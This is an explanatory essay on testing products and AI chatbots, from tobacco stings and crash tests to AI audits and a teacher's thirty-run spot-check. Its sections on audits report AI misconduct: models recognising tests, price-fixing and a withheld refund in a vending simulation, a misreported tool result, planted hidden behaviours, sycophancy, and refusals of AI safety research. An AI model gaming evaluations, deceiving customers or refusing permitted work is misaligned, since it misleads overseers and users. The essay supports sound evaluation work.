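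In December 2016 Consumer Reports tested the batteries of three new MacBook Pro models, for which Apple claimed up to ten hours of use. One model ran for 16 hours in its first test, 12.75 in its second and 3.75 in its third. Another ran for 19.5 hours and then for 4.5 (Fortune, 2016). A single test could have put either laptop well above or well below Apple's claim. Consumer Reports did not recommend any of the three models, the first time it had declined to recommend a MacBook.

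Apple traced the problem to Consumer Reports' testers switching off the web browser's cache, which stores parts of web pages so that the computer needn't download them again. According to MacRumors' *Consumer Reports Reverses Course, Recommends MacBook Pro Following New Testing* (2017), they do this on every laptop to keep conditions uniform. On the new MacBooks it triggered an intermittent bug that drained the battery. In a statement that BGR reprinted, Apple objected that customers don't use this setting and that it "does not reflect real-world usage".

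The bug was real and Apple fixed it, but few customers would have encountered it, so the short battery lives were a poor guide to ordinary use. A provocative prompt can likewise expose a real fault in a chatbot that most users never trigger. The dispute took only about three weeks to settle because Consumer Reports had the same laptops, the exact settings and a written procedure. It repeated the tests on the corrected software, and one model lasted 18.75 hours, according to HotHardware's *Consumer Reports Now Recommends MacBook Pro After Apple Fixes macOS Safari Bug*. Consumer Reports then recommended all three models.

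### Asking politely for cigarettes

Testing under uniform conditions can expose a fault that customers rarely encounter, as in the MacBook test, or miss one that they encounter often, as in inspections of tobacco shops.

US states have to keep the measured rate of illegal tobacco sales to minors under 20% or risk losing federal money. Inspectors measure the rate by sending a supervised teenager into a shop to ask for cigarettes. The teenager is usually a neatly dressed non-smoker whom the clerk has never met. Under the usual rules, the teenager gives their true age if asked, shows no identification and leaves quietly if the clerk refuses.

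DiFranza, Savageau and Bouchard (2001), in *Is the standard compliance check protocol a valid measure*, compared this routine with what young smokers do. They chose eight Massachusetts communities where official inspections had found at least 90% of shops obeying the law. Each of 160 shops had two visits on the same day, one from a non-smoker who followed the standard routine and one from a smoker of the same age and sex. The smoker tried to buy cigarettes in their usual way, and could chat, buy other things or lie about their age. Clerks sold to the non-smoker in 11 shops (7%) and to the smoker in 28 (18%).

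The researchers' best-known figure is larger. After they adjusted for the clerk's age and whether the clerk asked for identification, the smokers' odds of a sale were 5.7 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 22), compared with about three times as high before adjustment. Only ten teenagers took part, one pair per community, so part of the gap may come from the individuals rather than the routine. But the direction is clear enough to show that the official checks understated how easily a smoker could buy cigarettes.

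Results can depend heavily on who does the testing. Lee, Gregory and colleagues (2016), in *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*, reviewed ten experiments on these inspections. In one, three boys followed the same instructions, but their success rates ranged from 27% to 88%. The boys also improved with practice, from 46% in the first third of their attempts to 60% in the last. Two parents asking a chatbot the same list of questions could similarly get different results if one presses on after a refusal and the other gives up.

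Being a familiar customer also made a large difference. In another experiment in the review, young smokers told researchers that it helped to know the clerk. The researchers then had non-smoking teenagers visit a shop four times in about a week, buy sweets or a drink and be friendly. When they asked for cigarettes on the fifth visit, their odds of success were 5.5 times those of strangers. A tester with a new chatbot account is like a stranger in the shop, although being a familiar user can also bring more protection.

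Some of the findings were hard to predict. Teenagers who showed a genuine identity card when asked, proving they were too young, got cigarettes 12% of the time, compared with 2% for those who said they had no card. But a forged note from the teenager's father cut the odds of a sale by 87%, and clerks typically laughed at it. A tester who invents a cover story for a chatbot can't assume the story will make the test more realistic or more likely to succeed. The teacher would do better to ask a few pupils how they would get the answer out of the homework assistant, and then type what they suggest.

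The review also shows how little one visit can establish about a shop. In three Colorado counties, about 16% of shops sold to a minor on any single visit, but 25% did so on at least one of two visits. The second figure would have stayed close to 16% if the same shops had broken the law each time, and would have been about 30% if every shop had carried the same risk on each visit. The actual figure was in between, so evidently some shops were worse than others, but the result also depended a good deal on which clerk happened to be on duty. Chatbots likewise have some faults that recur when the same question is repeated and others that appear only some of the time.

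Lee and colleagues suggest that officials kept the routine artificial partly because they feared that courts would call anything more realistic entrapment. The researchers consider this fear largely unfounded, since offering someone an ordinary opportunity to break the law doesn't normally count as entrapment. Many lay testers of chatbots also keep their tests artificial, asking one direct question and accepting the first refusal, even though entrapment isn't a legal concern when testing a product.

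### Actors in the waiting room

Shop inspections rarely record whether the clerk suspected a test. Medical researchers have studied this more carefully, using actors called standardised patients. Each actor learns a medical history and presents the same illness to many doctors. In unannounced visits, the doctors don't know which patient is the actor, although in many studies they have agreed in advance to receive one.

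Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, point out that researchers know the right diagnosis when the patient is an actor, but usually know only what the doctor decided when the patient is real. Across several studies that used actors, doctors typically got the diagnosis right less than half the time.

The method can also separate what doctors know from what they do. A doctor may describe the correct treatment for a written case and then not give it to an actor with the same symptoms. Similarly, a chatbot may not behave the way it says it would. If the homework assistant says it never gives away solutions, the teacher still has to send it an equation as a pupil would to see what it does.

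How often doctors detect the actors varies widely and depends partly on what counts as detection. King, a researcher at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, found that health workers in Tanzania detected 5% of the actors, with higher rates in rural clinics, where a stranger stood out. When actors made 298 visits to primary care doctors in three US cities in 2003 and 2004, the detection rate was 5% counting only unambiguous cases and 24% counting any degree of suspicion.

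Detection was much more common when Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004) had actors visit trainee family doctors while posing as problem drinkers with high blood pressure or insomnia. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, the trainees detected the actors on 45 of 104 visits (43%). Common reasons were that the actor "did not act like a drinker" or came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients. An adult who plays a 13-year-old in complete, well-punctuated sentences may be just as easy to spot.

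The trainees scored substantially higher on visits where they detected the actor. This held when the researchers compared a trainee's detected visit with the same trainee's undetected one, so the difference wasn't simply due to better doctors being better at spotting actors. Kahan and colleagues infer that some of the poor care for drinkers came from priorities and attitudes rather than a lack of skill, because the trainees did better once they knew someone was assessing them.

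In the 298 US visits, detecting the actor had less effect on what doctors did. Doctors with strong suspicions referred the actor to a mental health specialist more often, but their prescriptions and follow-up plans did not clearly differ from those of other doctors. This may be because they were practising doctors with settled habits, whereas Kahan's trainees were used to actors in their exams and knew what an examiner would look for.

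Another comparison suggests that people perform much better when they know they are being tested, but it can't prove this. Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey (2011), in *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error*, combined two earlier studies that used the same actors and cases. In one, 111 specialists saw the actors unannounced in their own practices. In the other, 59 medical students knew that they were examining actors. The specialists' odds of planning appropriate care were less than half the students'. The researchers assume that specialists are more competent than students, and attribute the gap to the announcement. But the students were also in an examination centre, while the specialists presumably had other patients waiting, and either difference could have contributed.

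Researchers who send fake patients to doctors often don't report whether the doctors detected them. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) found no information about detection in 48 of 128 articles. Researchers who do report it usually ask the doctors afterwards whether they suspected anyone, and check whether they suspected the right person. This is difficult to copy with a chatbot, because the question itself suggests a test. Detection seems to make doctors more careful, if anything, but it can make a model less careful.

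### Cars built for the test

A company that knows what the testers will measure can improve only that. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier at 40 mph. Only a quarter of the car's width makes contact, so the impact bypasses the main front structure. Carmakers changed the structure of 97 models in response, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

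Four years later IIHS ran the test on the other side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results for seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings for the driver's side:

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
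| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The crash crushed the RAV4's cabin up to 13 inches more on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. The engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were each built differently on the two sides. The Forester looked the same on both sides but did much worse on the passenger's, probably because Subaru had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's.

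Carmakers' attention to the test doesn't explain every gap in the table. The ratings also depend on injuries to the dummies and how well the belts and airbags perform (Mueller and Nolan, 2016, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*). The Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, but the car lost its good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags. IIHS also says the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests.

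A second check makes the explanation more convincing for the worst cars, because it shows that the RAV4 was well protected wherever some organisation was testing it. IIHS crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, and both earned good ratings. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on what is the passenger's side in America, and many carmakers design one model for all markets. Only IIHS ran the narrower test, and it had previously run it only on the driver's side.

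Carmakers weren't cheating, since IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly, and drivers were safer as a result. IIHS began rating passenger protection in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that no midsize car in an early round had a poor or marginal structure. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. These weren't the same seven vehicles as in 2016, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but they suggest carmakers responded to this test too.

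A good result on a well-known AI test may be just as genuine and just as narrow. If the homework assistant's maker advertises high marks for withholding answers in algebra, the teacher will learn more from ten geometry questions than from ten more equations. As the Forester showed, things that look alike can perform differently, so the assistant may treat two kinds of question very differently even if they seem similar to the teacher.

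Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software in its diesel cars that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory, using signs such as steering wheel position, speed and journey length. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken with portable equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, when US regulators were refusing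 to approve its 2016 diesels, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

Two Volkswagens were enough to expose the problem because their emissions were far over the limit and every car with the same software behaved in much the same way. The engineers, who were not looking for cheating, measured the cars in ordinary use, where there was no test for the software to detect. A lay tester who uses the public app has much the same advantage. But the engineers' instrument gave the same kind of reading on the road and in the laboratory, so they could show that the laboratory result was misleading. A parent with a transcript from the app has no matching result from the company's own tests to compare it with.

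### What an undercover result proves

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, routinely cautions that the results of its undercover work are illustrative and cannot be generalised to a wider population. For example, GAO investigators applied for subsidised health insurance for 2014 in the names of 12 invented people, by telephone or online, and the federal marketplace approved 11 of them. This proved that an impostor could get through, but it couldn't establish what share of real impostors would, or what share of the people with insurance were impostors, because GAO had written the 12 applications itself to probe the marketplace's defences.

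Most short tests of chatbots can be read the same way. In November 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced feasible plans for attacks in covert tests. These results show that each product could produce such plans, but not how often it does.

GAO's caution applies only to undercover tests of a few cases that the investigators chose. If inspectors pick tobacco shops at random, they can estimate the share of all shops that would sell to the buyer they sent, using the same routine, on that day. Kwan and colleagues describe studies that sent actors to representative samples of doctors in several Indian cities. Even then, the results generalise only across what the researchers sampled, such as shops or doctors. The Massachusetts experiment shows how far off an inspection can be when it covers many shops but uses the wrong kind of buyer.

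Chatbot tests nearly always lack a sample of customers. A tester can check all ten leading products without sampling the people who use them.

### From dishwashers to conversations

Consumer Reports could retest its MacBooks in January because it still had them, and the important change since December was a fix that Apple had identified. A reporter who tests a chatbot can keep the transcript but not the product. Buying anonymously also protects a test of a chatbot less than a test of an appliance. An appliance leaves the company's control once someone buys it, but a chatbot's maker still runs the product and can change it for any account at any time.

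Faults in appliances are also easier to count than faults in chatbots. A computer can measure how much food is left on a bowl, but it is harder to judge whether a chatbot's hint gives too much away. Which? automatically gives a "Don't Buy" verdict to any product that fails its safety tests, whatever its other scores. A parent can apply the same rule to a chatbot that explains fractions well but gives a child advice on hiding an eating disorder. One such transcript may be reason enough to avoid the chatbot, even without an estimate of how often this happens.

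Endurance tests are harder to adapt. A machine can put ten years of wear on a mattress in a short time by rolling a barrel over it, because each roll is much like the last. But in a year of conversations with a teenager, each of the AI's replies affects what the teenager writes next, and perhaps what they come to believe, so a tester can't speed up the conversations without changing them.

Standardised patients offer a partial answer. The actors learn a set of facts about the person they are playing and which answer to give to each likely question, because a fixed script would soon stop making sense as the doctor asked questions. The teacher could prepare an imaginary pupil in the same way, deciding beforehand what the pupil understands, what mistake they make and how many hints they will accept before demanding the solution. Two colleagues could then play the same pupil even if their conversations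 with the assistant differed.

This still leaves out much of how people really use AI products. Kwan and colleagues note that researchers have not validated the method for repeated visits to one doctor, the closest match to talking to a chatbot every night. They also note that actors describe their symptoms more clearly than many patients do. Likewise, a teacher's imaginary pupil will probably be clearer than a real one about what they don't understand.

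In a typical year, Consumer Reports invites about three million members to answer surveys about the products they own, including what has broken, and combines the answers with its laboratory results. The surveys can pick up faults that are too rare or too slow to appear in a laboratory test. A school could do something similar at little cost by asking pupils, a month after they start using the homework assistant, how often it has simply given them the answer.

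But owners can report only the faults they notice. Anyone can tell that a washing machine has stopped, but a pupil who gets a wrong explanation may believe it, and one who gets a finished solution may see nothing to complain about. The teacher would have to check the pupils' reports against their saved chats or their results on a test taken without the assistant.

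## What do professional audits catch that spot-checks miss, and the reverse?

Professional auditors can sometimes read the company's incident records, question its staff or test the model with the assistant's filters switched off. The teacher can't do any of these, but can compare pupils' reports with their saved chats.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a standard for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. They define an audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, based on deep access to information the public doesn't have. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust it:

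| Level of assurance | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; safety records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
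| 3, high | Several years | Any system, decision or member of staff, with constant monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the two highest levels aren't feasible yet. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing work at level 1. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they openly acknowledge how little the lower levels can establish. A typical level 1 conclusion would begin "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", which is much narrower than "the product is safe".

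An audit could answer the question that the teacher's transcript left open. If the homework assistant gives a finished solution, an auditor with level 2 access could read its hidden instructions, look up which model answered, and repeat the request with each layer switched off in turn. The auditor could also ask the company whether it already knew about the fault.

### Letting a model do the typing

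Audits can also cover far more conversations than a person could type. Petri, the tool whose rankings of models closely matched those from ordinary WildChat conversations, automates most of the work. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a situation. One model, the auditor, turns the seed into a detailed scenario, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and send a different message. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript against fixed criteria. According to Anthropic, a researcher can use Petri to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

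In Petri's first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and found cases of deception and of help with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. The tool is free to use, and Meridian Labs now develops it with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which has more than 170 seeds.

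The number of conversations matters because some faults are rare. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, staff read the transcripts that had scored worst for misuse. In a few, the model had given significant help with making explosives or illegal drugs after the simulated user presented the request as science. A parent or reporter who held ten conversations would very probably have missed this.

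Petri's judge can make mistakes. It might, for example, favour Claude models, since Anthropic often uses one Claude model to judge another. Anthropic checked for this by showing several Claude models the same transcripts with different labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a transcript more leniently when it was labelled as Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

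Deep access doesn't always help auditors find a fault. Anthropic's *AuditBench* describes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measures how often an AI investigator identified the behaviour with different sets of tools. The most effective tools overall worked through conversation alone, using a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly with the easier cases. The result suggests that people outside AI companies can learn a lot without privileged access by asking many varied questions, although accidental faults may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Lay testers can vary their questions too, but they will struggle to ask as many.

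### Finding out why

Internal access seems more useful for explaining a fault already found. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, a faulty tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. A tester with only the transcript would know that this was false but not why the model wrote it.

Anthropic's researchers traced the internal activity behind the answer. The model had already computed 491 from the description of the problem, and this result outweighed the tool's output. They concluded that the substitution was not an attempt to deceive. However, internal signals associated with deception appeared just after the model wrote 491, which suggests that it then detected the mismatch.

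In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when someone wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room. Its internal activity showed that the model began treating the writer as a Russian speaker within the first few words, before any direct clue. From the outside, this would have looked like a random glitch. Anthropic was studying its own model in both cases, and the methods for reading internal activity are new, so these explanations are less certain than the transcripts.

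### One app, three kinds of test

The US standards agency NIST has tried combining professional methods with ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips.

NIST tested them in three ways. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. Professional assessors then labelled 508 of the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores out of ten for three of the applications, where a higher score is worse:

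| Test | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each application had a different task, so the scores can't be compared across applications, but the differences within each column are large. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts and best in field testing. The trip planner looked almost faultless on the fixed prompts but not when people used it.

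The fixed lists of prompts were as short as a lay spot-check. The meal planner's list had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease. The TV guide's list had three. A different set of eight meals might well have produced a very different score, so these professional audits also had too few questions.

The assessors and the users also disagreed about the same conversations. In field testing, the users' answers implied less risk than the assessors' labels for the trip planner (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal planner (2.03 against 3.56), but more for the TV guide (5.00 against 3.58). The TV guide's users reported no spoilers but gave it poor marks for being unhelpful and incomplete, which a test for spoilers alone would have missed. But someone who asks for a recipe may not notice an unsuitable ingredient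 that a trained assessor would catch.

These results illustrate a method rather than establish firm findings. Several of the users' scores fall exactly on steps of the questionnaire's scale, so they may come from very few people. In one set of ratings, the assessors reached a decision 630 times on whether an application had broken its rules, and couldn't tell another 111 times. NIST also accessed the applications through an API, so even its field testers weren't using the finished products that customers would get.

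### What limits an audit

Many outside evaluators have much less access than the word "audit" suggests. Brundage and colleagues found that most get no more than the public does, and that deeper access is rare. These outside assessments are usually one-off and voluntary. Companies can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it, and evaluators who want to be invited back depend on the companies' goodwill.

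An audit's findings can also be accurate for the system it examined but not for the one people use. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this "portfolio blindness", in which auditors check a company's best-known system but not a riskier one. Findings can also go out of date as the system changes, and a test through the API may not match how the app behaves. The teacher avoids the API problem by testing through the pupils' login page.

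Auditors mostly look for risks that someone has already thought of, and a company may have trained its model on questions very similar to theirs. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to misbehave. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent.

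Open-ended tests can reveal things that nobody was looking for. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, mainly to measure its ability. The model made more money than any before it, but it also tried to fix prices with competitors. It told one customer that a refund was coming, then decided in its private reasoning not to send it. Its instructions were to do whatever was needed to maximise profit, so this doesn't show how it would treat customers under normal instructions. But a check that ended after a few sales could easily have missed the unpaid refund.

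Outsiders can also notice problems that a company's own staff have missed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's employees used the models for their own work, but none had reported this as an obstacle. Anthropic reproduced the refusals and reduced them from around 60% of its test requests to 14% in Opus 4.6.

Professional checks can also be short. The institute had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6 for signs that it would sabotage safety research. It found none, but warned that such behaviour might be extremely rare or appear only when the model was confident that nobody would catch it. When the institute showed Opus 4.6 one test conversation and one real one, the model picked out the test 80% of the time.

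Apollo Research received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It saw no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial, time-consuming further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their joint summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its makers intend.

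Apollo could truthfully have reported that it had found nothing seriously wrong, but many readers would have taken that as a clean result. Its refusal to do so was more useful because readers learned that the clean runs meant very little. It also shows that expertise doesn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness.

### The update that "felt" slightly off

Informal impressions sometimes reveal what formal measures miss. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

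Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the launch specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also had staff talk to the model at length, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions. Afterwards it called this the wrong decision and said it would give spot-checks more weight and block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the A/B tests looked good.

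This is good evidence for having people talk to a product before its release, but weak evidence for lay spot-checks. The staff were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for the model's behaviour well. They presumably also knew how the earlier version talked, which a parent opening a chatbot for the first time doesn't. The users in the A/B test were the closest to lay testers, and they preferred the flattering version.

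OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, being right about this one is weak evidence that they can spot bad ones. OpenAI was investigating why one bad update got through, so it would naturally find the warnings that came before it, and it had less reason to look for false alarms about other updates.

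### When the users were right

Anthropic has twice confirmed faults that users reported and its own tests had missed. In August 2025 some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in the systems that run the model. The first affected only 0.8% of requests initially, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then the first fault was spreading, and at its peak it affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request affected.

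In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still finish a test task correctly. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations that had gone wrong unless users had sent them in as feedback.

A spot-check would have done no better at first. If the fault affected requests at random, ten questions in early August would have had about an 8% chance of hitting it at least once. At the peak, the chance would have been about 83%, but a tester would still have had to recognise the affected answer as worse than usual. Users noticed the problem because there were so many of them.

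In a more complicated case in spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. On 4 March, the company reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

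Nearly every kind of planned test would have missed the bug of 26 March. It appeared only when someone returned to a session left idle for more than an hour, so someone testing the tool in one sitting would not have seen it. It also got past Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and staff use of the tool. Staff were not always using the same version as the public, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their sessions. None of the three changes affected the API, so an auditor who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

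Anthropic tested the hidden instruction for several weeks before the release without noticing any loss. When it later removed lines from the hidden instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company credits users who sent in or published specific, reproducible examples with making it possible to find and fix the problems.

### From complaints to evidence

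These two cases don't show that user complaints are usually right. Anthropic's accounts don't give the share of complaints that came from people whose requests had been affected, and neither does OpenAI. Companies have little reason to publish an investigation that found nothing, so the known cases are a biased sample.

Chance alone would produce many sincere complaints. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot 20 questions a day, and 5% of its answers are poor. A typical user gets one poor answer a day, but about 16,000 people will get four or more on any given day, even if the product doesn't change. Many of them might conclude that the product had suddenly become worse, and a few hundred posts from them could look like a widespread fault.

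Users can also correctly notice a change but mistake its cause, as some probably did when they blamed the winter for GPT-4's unfinished programs. Anthropic likewise denies that it ever lowers Claude's quality because of high demand, and attributes the 2025 problems to the faults alone.

Complaints become stronger evidence when people investigate them together, which is the idea behind the "everyday" audits that Shen and colleagues described in 2021. One person's bad experience is weak evidence. If that person posts the exact request and 50 others try it, the result no longer depends on one account or one unlucky run, provided that those who see nothing wrong say so too.

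The company can then look for what the failures have in common. In the spring 2026 case, each of the three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. A report that Claude "seems stupid lately" could have fitted any of the changes or none, while a report that Claude forgot its plan after the user returned from lunch would have pointed to one. Dates also help, because engineers can compare them with the company's list of recent changes. The engineers can also compare the number of complaints with the number in a normal week, which outsiders usually can't do.

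Some faults will produce few complaints however many people use the product. Programmers soon notice when code doesn't run, but people who enjoy flattery have little reason to report it. In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings may have contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on answers that people marked with a thumbs-up. Someone has to decide in advance to look for faults that users like, whether in a professional audit or a teacher's ten-question spot-check.

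### Who has to be audited?

Outside audits of AI companies in the United States are slowly moving from voluntary towards mandatory. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The 3 December agreement sets deadlines for an earlier accord with the government, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding.

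The companies have also promised to set standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027 and to create independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord. According to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor. The deadline for hiring an auditor also leaves largely open what the auditor may see, so a company could meet it with an audit at level 1 or with something weaker.

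An Illinois law signed in July will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first state law of its kind.

Even a thorough audit under such rules might not answer a parent's or teacher's question. Brundage and colleagues compared California's and New York's laws on advanced AI, which require companies to publish safety plans, and found that neither covers harms that develop between people and chatbots, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The homework assistant may also fall outside the audits. If a small educational firm built it on a rented model, auditors of the model's developer could examine the model but would have no reason to look at the instructions that are supposed to stop the assistant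 from giving pupils the answer.

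## How should a short check be run, graded and reported?

No auditor is likely to check whether the homework assistant gives pupils the answer, so the teacher has to do it. One evening is enough for thirty runs, and with some planning those runs support a firmer conclusion than the original ten questions did.

### Thirty runs in one evening

The teacher begins by choosing a claim that 30 replies can test. "The assistant gives away the answer when a pupil asks for help with an equation" works because the teacher can mark it true or false for each reply, whereas "The assistant is safe for my class" is too broad. Before opening the app, the teacher writes down that giving away the answer means stating the value of *x*, or working through every line except the last, before the pupil has solved the equation. A teacher who left this until later might excuse a borderline reply from a tool they already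 liked.

The questions should come from pupils. The teacher asks the class to write down, anonymously, what they would type if they were stuck on an equation, and draws five of the slips at random. One of the five is "is x=7 right for 3x+5=20". The teacher types each question exactly as the pupil wrote it, in six new chats with memory off, which makes 30 runs. Going through all five questions and then starting again is better than asking one question six times in a row. If the product switched to another model halfway through the evening, the switch would then affect all five questions and not look like a difference between them.

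The teacher adds three harmless control questions that the assistant ought to answer outright, such as what "coefficient" means, and leaves them out of the 30. An assistant that answered every message with "What do you think?" would never give away a solution, but it would be useless. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that Microsoft's Copilot refused to explain one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, apparently because the subject triggered a safety filter. A test that counted only harmful replies would have scored this refusal as a success.

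The teacher also continues one conversation for 20 messages, playing a pupil who rejects the hints and eventually demands the answer. A first reply can be a very poor guide to later ones. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user mentioned suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots. The first reply recommended outside help 99.7% of the time. The user then declined it up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. A tester who read only the first replies would have found the 17 chatbots almost identical in recommending help. These tests used the API without hidden instructions, so the apps may behave differently.

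The user's reactions also affect how the chatbot behaves. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied conversations with a simulated teenager at the point where the chatbot set a limit, then continued each copy with a different reaction. When the teenager pushed back, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had hidden instructions saying that it was talking to a teenager. The teacher can make a similar comparison by playing a second pupil who accepts the first hint.

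Finally, the teacher records the date and time, the type of account and its stated age, the settings, whether the test used the app or the website, and any model name on the screen. Saving the full chats takes a few minutes and allows later comparison.

### Three failures on one question

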